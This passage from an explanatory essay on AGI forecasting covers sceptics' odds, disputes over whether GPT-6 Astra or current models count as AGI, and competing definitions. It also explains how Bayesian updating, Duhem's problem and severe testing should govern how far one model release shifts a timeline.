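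Other predictions are about money. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, Bouchard (2025) expects a financial crash far larger than the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI Could Become ‘WeWork Of AI’*, Marcus compares OpenAI with WeWork, the office-sharing company whose valuation collapsed. A crash would slow scaling by cutting its funding, but it would be weak evidence of what scaling could have achieved, because companies can fail even when their technology works.

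### A sceptic's odds and conditions

Yarrow Bouchard has given some of the most explicit odds against early AGI. In November 2025 she put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000. She writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people take short timelines seriously. Her post *On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI* cites stock market investors' lack of concern, the small effect of AI on productivity and slow progress in robotics.

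Later that month she cut this to less than 1 in 5,000. She had been comparing AGI with a long-shot candidate winning the US presidency, and she found that one forecaster had put such a candidate's chances in 2016 at 1 in 5,000. She explained that she had changed only the number, not her sense of how unlikely AGI is. In a later comment, Bouchard put the chance of AGI in the next decade at much less than 0.01%.

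Bouchard's odds differ from other forecasters' partly because of how she defines AGI. She requires it to match people in reliability, in handling new problems, and in how little data it needs to learn. A model that did nearly all human cognitive work but needed more data than people do to learn it would not qualify. Bouchard thinks no such model could exist, but someone who disagrees on that point could accept the rest of her argument and still give far higher odds.

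Byrnes agrees with Bouchard that language models won't reach AGI, but he thinks her odds are far too confident and would have accepted a figure below 20%. He argues that AI went from the first GPT to the models of 2025 in seven years, and that the method that replaces language models may already exist in some obscure paper. Bouchard answers with slower cases, such as the 41 years between an early version of backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, and its breakthrough in image recognition. A handful of examples on each side can't establish a typical waiting time. This favours Byrnes, because odds as extreme as hers need strong grounds for ruling out the fast cases.

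To her credit, Bouchard lists what would change her mind and scores each item out of five for importance:

- Real progress on problems such as generalisation, data efficiency, continual learning and reliability (5)
- Language models that independently produce correct new ideas in science or other fields (5)
- Self-driving cars that need no human help and no artificially easy conditions (4)
- Profitable and impressive new uses of humanoid robots (4)
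- Uses of AI profitable enough for customers to justify the present investment (3)
- A system that learns the strategy game StarCraft II by reinforcement learning alone, without imitating people first and with no more practice than an earlier system needed (3)

One forum member replied that AI had already achieved the first five "to substantial degrees". Bouchard objected that this phrase could mean almost anything, and that people are still involved in operating Waymo's cars. Another member asked whether a score of 40% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, would suggest that original mathematics from AI was coming. Bouchard saw little connection, because models had done well on written tests for years without producing new ideas. The member answered that by this standard, nothing could count as evidence that models would do something until they had done it.

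His complaint is fair, but models can at least meet Bouchard's condition. Their solutions to open problems in mathematics look like correct new ideas, though it is still unclear how much human guidance they had. If they had little, one of her two most important conditions is at least partly met, and odds of less than 1 in 10,000 become hard to defend.

A different sceptic said in an online discussion that they would give short timelines a probability of at least 75% if models began to act as competent agents. They agreed that a time horizon beyond 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would be enough, and offered to bet on it. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, estimates that agents' time horizons already exceed 100 hours on some software tasks. That meets the sceptic's condition only if those tasks are realistic enough.

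## The case that no single model can decide the question

In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is no threshold at which AI's abilities or effects suddenly change. They reject the view, held by most people who argue about scaling, that AGI will either arrive on some date or never arrive. They think a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to change their plans.

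### Why a release might reveal so little

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because an explosion leaves no doubt that a bomb works, and because the bomb changed world politics almost at once. They expect AGI to have no such unmistakable test and no such immediate effect.

AI changes the economy only when people use it. In Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's account, developers build a model and turn it into products, then users learn to work with those products, and organisations and laws adapt. A model release completes only the first step, and the later steps took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor found a smaller delay of the same kind in ChatGPT. Hardly anyone was using OpenAI's reasoning models nearly a year after their release, and use rose sharply only when GPT-5 began choosing the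 model automatically. But this example also suggests that some delays can end quickly, since a single product update removed the obstacle.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone could tell when a system had become AGI. Some definitions depend on AI's effects, such as outperforming people at most jobs. Laboratory tests can't measure these effects, because they depend partly on what society allows. For example, an AI system can't replace a medical researcher if nobody lets it run experiments on patients. Other definitions require human-like understanding, which is hard to observe from outside. Most definitions rely on test scores, which developers can raise without making a model more useful. They conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, and later added that even this might not be possible.

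GPT-5's release in August 2025 disappointed many people, and some of them took a new interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's work. The two found this strange. They explained in their renamed newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly. Neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should therefore change whether people accept their view.

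Narayanan and Kapoor differ from critics who expect scaling to stall. In November 2025 they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. Both groups thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or beat human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will still do many jobs better than the best AI for at least 50 years.

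### What would prove them wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor say what would count against their view, which can look unfalsifiable because it survives every release. The *Common Ground* essay defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if companies develop and deploy such a system within a decade. They have also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

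The concession about strong AGI narrows their claim. They think a laboratory couldn't build such a system just by enlarging a language model, because the system would need long contact with the real world. A single model could contradict that. If a company released a system that learned almost any remote job as a good new employee does, employers would find out within months, whatever anyone called it. So their argument is convincing about ordinary releases, but it doesn't rule out a decisive one.

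The comparison with electricity also gets weaker as AI gets more capable. People had to do all the work of redesigning factories around electric motors. A system with the abilities of a good employee could use the software a company already has and help with the reorganising. Laws, physical experiments and the need to earn customers' trust would still slow it down.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replies that it expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that such limits no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design can't remove bottlenecks outside the system, though they admit that their whole view is more likely to be wrong if AI does come to improve itself. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that. METR's estimate that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic makes this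 judgement look doubtful, but it is little evidence of how fast other industries will adopt AI.

### What people meant when they said AGI had arrived

In February 2026 four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in the journal *Nature* that AGI already exists. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks define general intelligence as competence across many fields, with strong performance in each. As Erika Johnson explains in the university's account, they don't require perfection or mastery of every task, because no human being has either. They weigh three levels of evidence:

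- adequate conversation and basic literacy
- expert work, such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields
- revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make

They think current models have reached the first two levels, and that this is enough because we ask no more of people.

Their case is unusually clear about its standard, but it relies on evidence that is reliable for judging people. Someone who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly also remember last week's conversation and learn a new job. An AI model can have one of these abilities without the others. According to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, a Google DeepMind paper published a month later describes today's models as "jagged". The paper proposes that AGI should at least match the median adult in each of ten faculties, including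 learning, memory and social cognition, so strength in mathematics can't make up for a poor memory.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also said in March that AGI had arrived. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when AI could build a company worth $1 billion. Huang said it already could, and added that Fridman hadn't required the company to keep that value. In the same conversation, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

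The biggest dispute began on 3 September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide. OpenAI has used two definitions of AGI. Its 2018 charter requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while a looser definition requires systems "generally smarter than humans". Brockman used the looser one, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Three days later, Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived with Astra, but he gave no definition. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI and sold it the chips for Astra.

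OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were once due to end when OpenAI reached AGI, which a 2023 contract reportedly defined as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. In April 2026, according to the technology blog Tech Trenches, the companies agreed that the payments would run through 2030 regardless of technical progress. When reporters asked in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. Siegler quotes him calling it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

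Experts who rejected the claim about Astra used stricter standards. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here*, 2026) that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive capabilities. He expected researchers to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that no definition of AGI is stable enough to support a verdict. The economist Basil Halperin compared AI with a well-educated adult. He described asking an AI model to move his music playlists to another service, which it did, but only after three hours of his supervision (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026). His story is weak evidence about Astra because he was using the older GPT-5.6.

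Walsh and Brockman could both be right. A system could be generally smarter than humans and still make many childish mistakes, and a single one is enough to fail Walsh's standard. But Sarma and colleagues found that better definitions would not end the wider dispute about timelines.

### One model, several verdicts

Suppose a laboratory releases a model that gets top marks in written exams. It does most desk work as well as a typical employee, but in law it is no better than the average lawyer. It keeps no memory of a job after finishing it, it can't control a robot, and few companies have tried it yet.

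Whether this model is AGI depends on the definition, and the forecasting site Metaculus alone offers several. One question, about "human-machine intelligence parity", relies on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, while some of the site's other criteria for AGI include robotics.

| Definition | Does the model qualify? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus's parity question | Yes | It does very well in written exams |
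| Nearly all the cognitive work humans can do | Arguably | It does most desk work but can't build up experience in a job |
| Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | It is only average in law |
| Better than humans at most economically valuable work | Not yet known | Much valuable work is physical, and few employers have tried it |
| Metaculus criteria that include robotics | No | It can't control a robot |

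Later changes could alter one of these verdicts without altering the others. Better legal work might satisfy the 90th-percentile definition but wouldn't help satisfy the robotics one. Wide adoption could settle the question about economically valuable work without any change to the model. A forecaster therefore needs a separate date for each definition. Anyone who waits until after the release to choose a definition can pick one that gives the answer they want.

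### Who moved the goalposts

Each side accuses the other of doing this. The consultancy Forrester, which thinks AGI has arrived but is "just barely competent", accuses Gary Marcus. Marcus had helped develop a definition based on the abilities of a well-educated adult. Forrester complains that after Astra's launch he turned to a list of ten tasks from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence.

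Marcus agreed the bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, soon after Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, before the definition appeared in 2025, so he did not invent the list in response to Astra. Forrester is right, however, that the list sets a higher bar than the definition. One task is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do. Marcus and Brundage say they drew the tasks from criteria both for AGI and for intelligence "on par with leading humans". A model that failed the list could therefore still be AGI by the definition Marcus helped to write.

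Critics who say that optimists have lowered the bar can point to much older standards that don't resemble the test of a company being briefly worth $1 billion. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recalls that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. When the physicist Mark Gubrud coined the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, he meant systems usable in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

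But the low bar is old too. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the term independently in the early 2000s. He and his colleagues wanted a name for systems that could handle many kinds of problem, because each AI system of the day could do only the task it was trained for. Someone who cares mainly about that contrast can say AGI arrived very early. Sloan, in *Winter Garden*, chooses GPT-3 in 2020, because it beat specialised models on a wide range of language tasks. People never agreed on one standard, so the fair question is whether a particular person has changed their own, and why.

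People sometimes have good reason to drop a test. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if a judge could not tell it from a person in a text conversation. In the mid-1960s the chatbot Eliza fooled some users with simple rules and stock questions such as "Why do you think that is?" In 2014 another chatbot passed a Turing test competition even though it lacked most human cognitive skills. These programs showed that a machine could imitate conversation without general intelligence. In a 2025 study judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but by then people had had reason to distrust the test for decades.

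A person who rejects a test after a model passes it should be able to show how a system could pass without the ability in question. Otherwise, they are simply refusing to accept the result. They should also name a better test before the next result comes in, so that they can't go on rejecting tests forever.

Optimists who relax a standard should also give a reason. The *Nature* comment justifies leaving out physical skills by noting that the physicist Stephen Hawking lost nearly all movement and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Huang gave no reason for dropping the billion-dollar company from his standard between March and September.

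In November 2025, months before the release of ARC-AGI-3, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that models might soon saturate even that test, and that high benchmark scores don't show that AI can do the corresponding job. They can therefore discount Astra's high score on ARC-AGI-3 without changing their position, but they also can't use a low score on such a test as evidence for their view.

### Questions that can be settled

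People can also agree on something to check instead of arguing about the word "AGI". Marcus and Brundage have bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of the ten tasks on their list by the end of 2027. Neither can change the list now, and a panel of judges will decide the outcome. The result will show which of them better predicted what AI would be able to do, but it won't establish whether AGI exists.

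Even a fixed question may measure the wrong thing. Exam questions are quick to mark, but a model can do well on them and still do a job badly. Whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work matters far more, but that may not become clear until years after the release of the model that made it possible. A compromise is to give models real jobs of increasing length and difficulty and record how much help they need. Narayanan and Kapoor are moving in this direction with the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project to measure what AI agents can do. They want to use it to warn people when agents have the ability needed for large effects in a particular field, though they stress that ability alone won't always be enough.

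Halperin proposes an economic measure that needs no definition of AGI. If investors expect AI to make the economy grow much faster, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Growth of 10% a year would mean real rates near 10%. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, which Halperin attributes partly to spending on AI infrastructure, but Astra's release barely moved them. He also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell slightly, on average, around major model releases. Halperin thinks this suggests the releases disappointed investors. But interest rates reflect only what investors believe, so a very strong model might not move them if investors already expected it.

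## How far one model's result should change a forecast

A forecaster who already expected a result has little reason to change their forecast when it arrives. Forecasters can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, to work out how much a particular result should count.

The rule is simplest with odds. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, uses a medical example. For every sick patient in a group there are four healthy ones, so the odds that a given patient is sick are 1 to 4. A test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. A positive result is therefore three times as probable if the patient is sick, and this figure of three is the likelihood ratio. The rule multiplies the two:

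prior odds × likelihood ratio = new odds

(1 : 4) × 3 = 3 : 4

The patient now has a 3 in 7 chance of being sick, or about 43%. The positive result more than doubled the probability, but the patient is still more likely to be healthy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes the likelihood ratio as the degree to which a hypothesis "surpasses its negation as a predictor of the data". However impressive a result looks, it doesn't change the odds between two hypotheses that made it equally probable.

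### An illustrative example

Suppose a forecaster is considering three hypotheses: scaling is sufficient for AGI, scaling will keep improving models but fall short of AGI, or the returns to scaling are nearly exhausted. Before the next frontier model comes out, she writes down how probable each hypothesis is and how probable each result would be if that hypothesis were true. "Trend" means the recent pace of improvement on a broad measure such as the ECI. The numbers are illustrative.

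| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Chance of a below-trend model | Chance of an on-trend model | Chance of an above-trend model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling suffices | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Scaling helps but falls short | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Returns are nearly exhausted | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Say the model turns out below trend. She multiplies each starting probability by the chance of that result, which gives 0.06, 0.10 and 0.14. These add up to 0.30, so the new probability that scaling suffices is 0.06/0.30, or 0.20. The same steps give her answers for the other results:

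| Hypothesis | Before | After a below-trend model | After an on-trend model | After an above-trend model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling suffices | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Scaling helps but falls short | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Returns are nearly exhausted | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

An on-trend model is the most likely result, at 51%, and she would learn the least about AGI from it. It would halve the probability that returns are nearly exhausted. But it would barely change the relative odds of "scaling suffices" and "scaling falls short", because the result was about equally likely under both. Most critics of scaling disagree with people like Brockman about which of those two hypotheses is true.

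Her conclusions depend on the chances in the first table as much as on her starting probabilities. Nobody can measure those chances the way doctors measure a test's accuracy, because there is no large sample of worlds in which scaling suffices. A supporter of scaling who thinks progress is erratic might put the chance of a below-trend model, if scaling suffices, at 0.35 instead of 0.15. A weak model would then lower that person's probability that scaling suffices only from 0.40 to 0.37. Two people can therefore start with the same probabilities, see the same model and still disagree, without either making an arithmetic mistake.

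The list of hypotheses may also be incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* warns that a hypothesis nobody has considered yet may fit the evidence better than any on the list. For example, returns from scaling might be nearly exhausted while better methods keep models on trend. A forecaster who left out that possibility would wrongly credit scaling with the gains.

### When a release may not be a real test

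A weak model counts against scaling only if the developer scaled something up. The developer may have used little more compute than before, or built a smaller model because it was cheaper to run. People still argue over whether GPT-5 was a real test of scaling. To predict a strong model, the scaling hypothesis needs a further assumption, called an auxiliary assumption, that the release used much more compute.

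Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the release was not a real test of scale. If it was not, she expects a below-trend, on-trend or above-trend model with probabilities of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, whichever hypothesis is true. She averages this case with the one in which the release was a real test, so the probability of a below-trend model if scaling suffices becomes 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.275. After she does the same for the other hypotheses, a below-trend model lowers her probability for "scaling suffices" to 0.31 rather than 0.20.

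The doubt also weakens the evidence from a strong model, so an above-trend result now raises the probability of "scaling suffices" to 0.55 instead of 0.63. A forecaster who applies the doubt only to disappointing models is not following the rule.

The more a forecaster doubted beforehand that the release would be a real test, the less a weak model should change the forecast. A weak model would lower the probability of "scaling suffices" to 0.23 if the forecaster had seen a 10% chance that the release was no real test, but only to 0.38 if that chance had been 90%. If a flawed test seemed unlikely before the release, the possibility of one shouldn't preserve much of anyone's confidence afterwards.

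The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that scientists can only test hypotheses in groups. When a prediction fails, something in the group is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". One of his examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, is Léon Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. On the particle theory, light should have travelled faster in water than in air, and on the wave theory, more slowly. Foucault found that it travelled more slowly. Duhem argued that this refuted only the combination of the particle theory and the other assumptions Newton and his successors had made about how light particles behave, so physicists could have kept the particles and changed the other assumptions.

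When Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Observers found that planet, Neptune, in 1846. Le Verrier later gave the same kind of explanation for an oddity in Mercury's orbit, proposing a planet called Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the oddity.

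### Sharing out the blame

Bayes' rule offers an answer to Duhem's problem, which is to divide the blame according to how probable each assumption was beforehand. The psychologist Samuel Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, gives a formula for the simplest case. A core claim h and an auxiliary assumption a together rule out a result d, while every other combination makes d certain. After d happens, the probability of the core claim is:

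P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

If someone is 90% sure of the core claim and 50% sure of the auxiliary assumption, the failed prediction lowers their confidence in the core claim to 82%. If they are 90% sure of both, their confidence in the core claim falls to 47%. As Gershman stresses, people who protect a strongly held belief may therefore be reasoning correctly, though motivated reasoning also exists.

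Frontier models rarely fail so clearly, but the same thing happens with the chances in the illustrative example. A believer might start with 90% on "scaling suffices", 8% on "falls short" and 2% on "nearly exhausted", and a sceptic with 5%, 25% and 70%. Before the release, both think there is a 50% chance that it will be no real test. After a below-trend model, the believer still puts 87% on "scaling suffices" and raises the chance that the release was no real test to 70%, while the sceptic lowers that chance to 42%. They now disagree about whether the test was fair, even though both followed the rules of probability.

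The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* that this sort of calculation doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't establish which hypothesis is wrong. She points out that scientists often do find out, by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately.

Her advice is sound even for someone who prefers Bayes' rule. The weak model lowered the original forecaster's belief in "scaling suffices" to 0.31. If the developer then published the training compute, her belief should fall to 0.20 if the release was a real test of scaling, or return to 0.40 if it wasn't. Either change is about as large as the one the weak model caused, so the technical details of a disappointing release can matter as much as its scores.

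Duhem's point also has limits. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that people often move from the modest claim that it is always logically possible to blame some other assumption to the much stronger claim that doing so is reasonable. If a developer used a hundred times the compute, trained the model fully and still got a poor result on several good tests, a supporter of scaling could keep looking for excuses, but each would have to be less probable than the last.

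### Falsification and protected claims

Karl Popper thought a scientific theory should rule out some observations, so that seeing one would prove it false. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, although no number of white swans can prove it. Falsification is the extreme case of Bayesian updating, in which the observed result had zero probability under the hypothesis. No probability in the forecaster's first table is zero, so no result there can falsify any of her hypotheses.

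Popper's asymmetry makes one side of the scaling debate easier to refute than the other. A single success would refute the claim that scaling will never produce AGI and prove the claim that some amount of scaling will. But no series of failures could disprove the second claim, since the next model might be large enough. It can be refuted only if it includes a limit, such as a date or an amount of compute.

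Popper also distrusted ad hoc rescues, meaning assumptions that people add only to save a theory from a bad result. Nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether. When an experiment failed to detect it, George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz proposed an electrical effect of exactly the right size to hide it. Gershman quotes Popper's complaint that this "merely served to restore agreement between theory and experiment".

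A strict ban on rescuing theories from failed predictions would have thrown out Newton's theory before anyone found Neptune. Imre Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, distinguished "naive" falsificationism from more sophisticated versions and made the research programme central to his own account. According to PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos*, a programme has a hard core that its supporters refuse to give up and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they are willing to revise. Lakatos judged a programme by whether its revisions led to new predictions, some of which came true. The proposal of a planet beyond Uranus was a good revision by this standard, because it predicted where astronomers would find Neptune.

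An excuse in the AGI debate deserves some credit if it leads to a prediction that comes true. If supporters say a model disappointed because it used too little compute, they should expect a later model with much more compute to return to the trend. If critics say a high score came from the harness, they should expect the score to fall sharply without it. If one side needs a new excuse after every release and none of its old ones led to a successful prediction, Lakatos would say that its programme is degenerating, even though no single model has refuted it.

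### Severe tests

A hypothesis can survive many model releases without being properly tested. Under the minimum standard in *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2019), a claim hasn't passed a severe test if little or nothing was done that would have refuted it. According to Mayo (2004), a test that finds no error is good evidence that the error is absent if the test would very probably have detected it had it been present.

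Suppose we test the claim that scaling suffices by checking whether a model is on trend or better. According to the forecaster's table, the model would have a 70% chance of failing if returns to scaling were nearly exhausted, so the test is moderately good at detecting that. But the model would have only a 25% chance of failing if scaling helps but falls short of AGI. A pass would therefore be weak evidence that scaling suffices, however much benchmark scores improved.

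A more severe test would look for something that the critics think language models can't do, such as learning an unfamiliar job from about as much experience as a person needs. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the next model has a 30% chance of passing if scaling suffices, 2% if scaling falls short and 1% if returns are nearly exhausted. A pass would raise the probability that scaling suffices from 0.40 to 0.92, but a failure would lower it only to 0.32, because the next model would probably fail even if scaling suffices.

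Mayo distinguishes a well-tested claim from a probable one, so she doesn't treat severity as another way to arrive at a probability. Mayo (2025) discusses the dispute with Bayesians who deny that severity should matter at all in inference. They appeal to the Likelihood Principle, under which the evidence in a result depends only on how probable each hypothesis made that result. Results the test could have produced but didn't are then irrelevant.

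The dispute matters most when someone chooses which results to show. Suppose a company runs a model on thirty benchmarks and publishes the five best scores. Mayo (2024) lists this kind of cherry-picking among the practices that leave a claim poorly tested, because the company would have found some good scores to publish whatever the model was like. A careful Bayesian can reach much the same conclusion by treating the evidence as "the company published five good scores", which was very likely under every hypothesis. Someone who ignores how the scores were chosen will go wrong with either method.

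### Why the expected change is zero

In the example of learning a job, the forecaster has a 13% chance of moving about 52 percentage points towards "scaling suffices" and an 87% chance of moving about 8 points away from it. Weighted by their chances, the two moves cancel out.

LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction must balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other. In the main example, the forecaster's three possible beliefs after the release are 0.20, 0.43 and 0.63, with chances of 0.30, 0.51 and 0.19. Their weighted average is 0.40, the same as her belief before the release. If the average were higher, she would expect to become more confident, so she should already be more confident now.

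Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the mistake with witch trials. In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who had heard the confessions of condemned women, wrote that accusers took a bad life as proof of a woman's guilt. They took a good life as proof too, because they said witches try to seem virtuous. The accusers counted every possible observation as evidence of guilt, so no observation was actually evidence of it.

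It is a mistake to treat a strong model as proof that scaling works but a weak one as proof only that the developer used too little compute. That explanation may be correct, but if a strong result would have raised someone's confidence in scaling, a weak one must lower it a little. Critics make the same mistake when they dismiss every strong model as a product of its harness but count every weak one against scaling.

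She expects her belief to move even though the possible rises and falls average out to zero. In the main example, her belief in "scaling suffices" moves by an average of 12 percentage points, up or down. When there is a 50% chance that the release is no real test, the average move is 6 points. Before a release, the size of the average move is one reasonable measure of how much she can hope to learn from it.

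The rule also applies to dates. A forecaster who is sure that next year's models will persuade her to expect AGI sooner should expect it sooner today. Metaculus's median for AGI moved decades earlier between 2020 and 2026. A long move in one direction can mean that forecasters were slow to react, but it can also mean that the evidence kept surprising them.

### Several models in a row

Several results that point the same way can change a forecast more than one result can, because their likelihood ratios multiply if the results are independent given each hypothesis. Two below-trend models, if both were real tests, would lower the probability of "scaling suffices" from 0.40 to 0.07. But a below-trend model followed by an above-trend one would leave it at 0.45, so someone who reacted strongly to each headline would change their mind twice and end up close to where they began.

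In 1919, two expeditions independently measured how far the Sun bends starlight. Einstein's theory predicted 1.75 arcseconds, and Newton's predicted half as much if light has gravitational mass. One team measured 1.61 ± 0.31 arcseconds, and the other measured 1.98 ± 0.12. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the first team's figure alone was about 15 times as probable under Einstein's theory as under Newton's. Both theories predicted definite numbers, and a problem with one team's telescope would not have affected the other's measurement.

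Successive AI models provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. Several releases may share the same pretrained model, so counting each as a new test of pretraining would count one training run several times. Competing laboratories may also face the same shortage of chips or data, copy one another's methods and report scores on the same flawed benchmark.

Suppose, as before, that each release has a 50% chance of not being a real test. The doubts about each release might be independent. Or they might all have one cause, so that either every release in the run was a real test or none was.

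| Below-trend models in a row | "Scaling suffices" if the doubts are separate | "Scaling suffices" if they share one cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

If four weak models share a cause, she learns little more from them than she would from three weak models if the doubts about each were independent. Four weak models are still far more informative than one, and they would be even more informative if they came from different laboratories, used different data and chips, and did badly on different kinds of test.

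### From a belief about scaling to a date

To turn all this into a timeline, the forecaster also needs to say when AGI would arrive under each hypothesis. Suppose she gives these chances, again only as an illustration:

| AGI by the end of | If scaling suffices | If scaling falls short | If returns are nearly exhausted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| 2035 | 75% | 20% | 10% |
| 2045 | 95% | 50% | 35% |

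AGI is possible in every column because people might find another method. Her overall chance for each date is the average of the three columns, weighted by how probable she thinks each hypothesis is. A new model changes the weights and therefore the dates. The medians below assume probability is spread evenly between the years in the table.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2045 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
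| Before the release | 18% | 40% | 65% | 2039 |
| After a below-trend model | 11% | 26% | 52% | 2044 |
| After a below-trend model that may be no real test | 15% | 34% | 59% | 2041 |
| After an on-trend model | 20% | 43% | 68% | 2038 |
| After an above-trend model | 27% | 54% | 78% | 2034 |

A weak model moves her median five years later, or two years if she doubts that the model was a real test. She still gives some chance to AGI by 2030, and she now gives a 48% chance to AGI arriving after 2045 or never. Reporting only the median would hide both of these probabilities.

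The forecaster can also apply Bayes' rule directly to the dates. For each year, she multiplies the old probability of AGI in that year by the chance of seeing this result if AGI were going to arrive then, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With her numbers, a below-trend model has a 17% chance if AGI comes by 2030 and a 41% chance if it comes after 2045 or never, so seeing one moves probability from the early years to the late ones.

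The example keeps the dates fixed within each hypothesis, but a model's results also provide evidence about the pace of progress. Someone certain that scaling suffices would still believe that after a below-trend model, but they could still change their AGI forecast from five years away to ten. Two forecasters can therefore move their dates by the same amount for different reasons, one because she doubts that scaling will suffice and the other because he expects it to take longer.

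Time passing without AGI is also evidence. If 2030 ends without AGI, and the forecaster has learned nothing else, her belief that scaling suffices should fall from 0.40 to 0.29, because AGI was most likely to arrive by then under that hypothesis. Her probability of AGI by 2035 should fall from 40% to 26%, which is a larger drop than the one after a weak model that may not have been a real test.

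## What disappointing models have shown

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, and GPT-5, released that August, did the most to persuade people that scaling was failing. GPT-4.5 was an attempt to train a larger model. Many people judged GPT-5 as one too, although it probably wasn't.

### Orion and GPT-4.5

OpenAI had high hopes for GPT-4.5, which was known internally as Orion. In May 2024 Altman told staff it would probably be significantly better than the last flagship model, according to a report in The Information quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, expected to see it around the middle of that year. Two former employees later said OpenAI had originally meant it to be GPT-5, as Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*.

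Early results encouraged these hopes. Staff quoted in *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* said that Orion was about as good as GPT-4 only a quarter of the way through its training. This was less promising than it sounds, because finishing the run would only quadruple the compute used so far, while GPT-4 had used roughly a hundred times as much as GPT-3.

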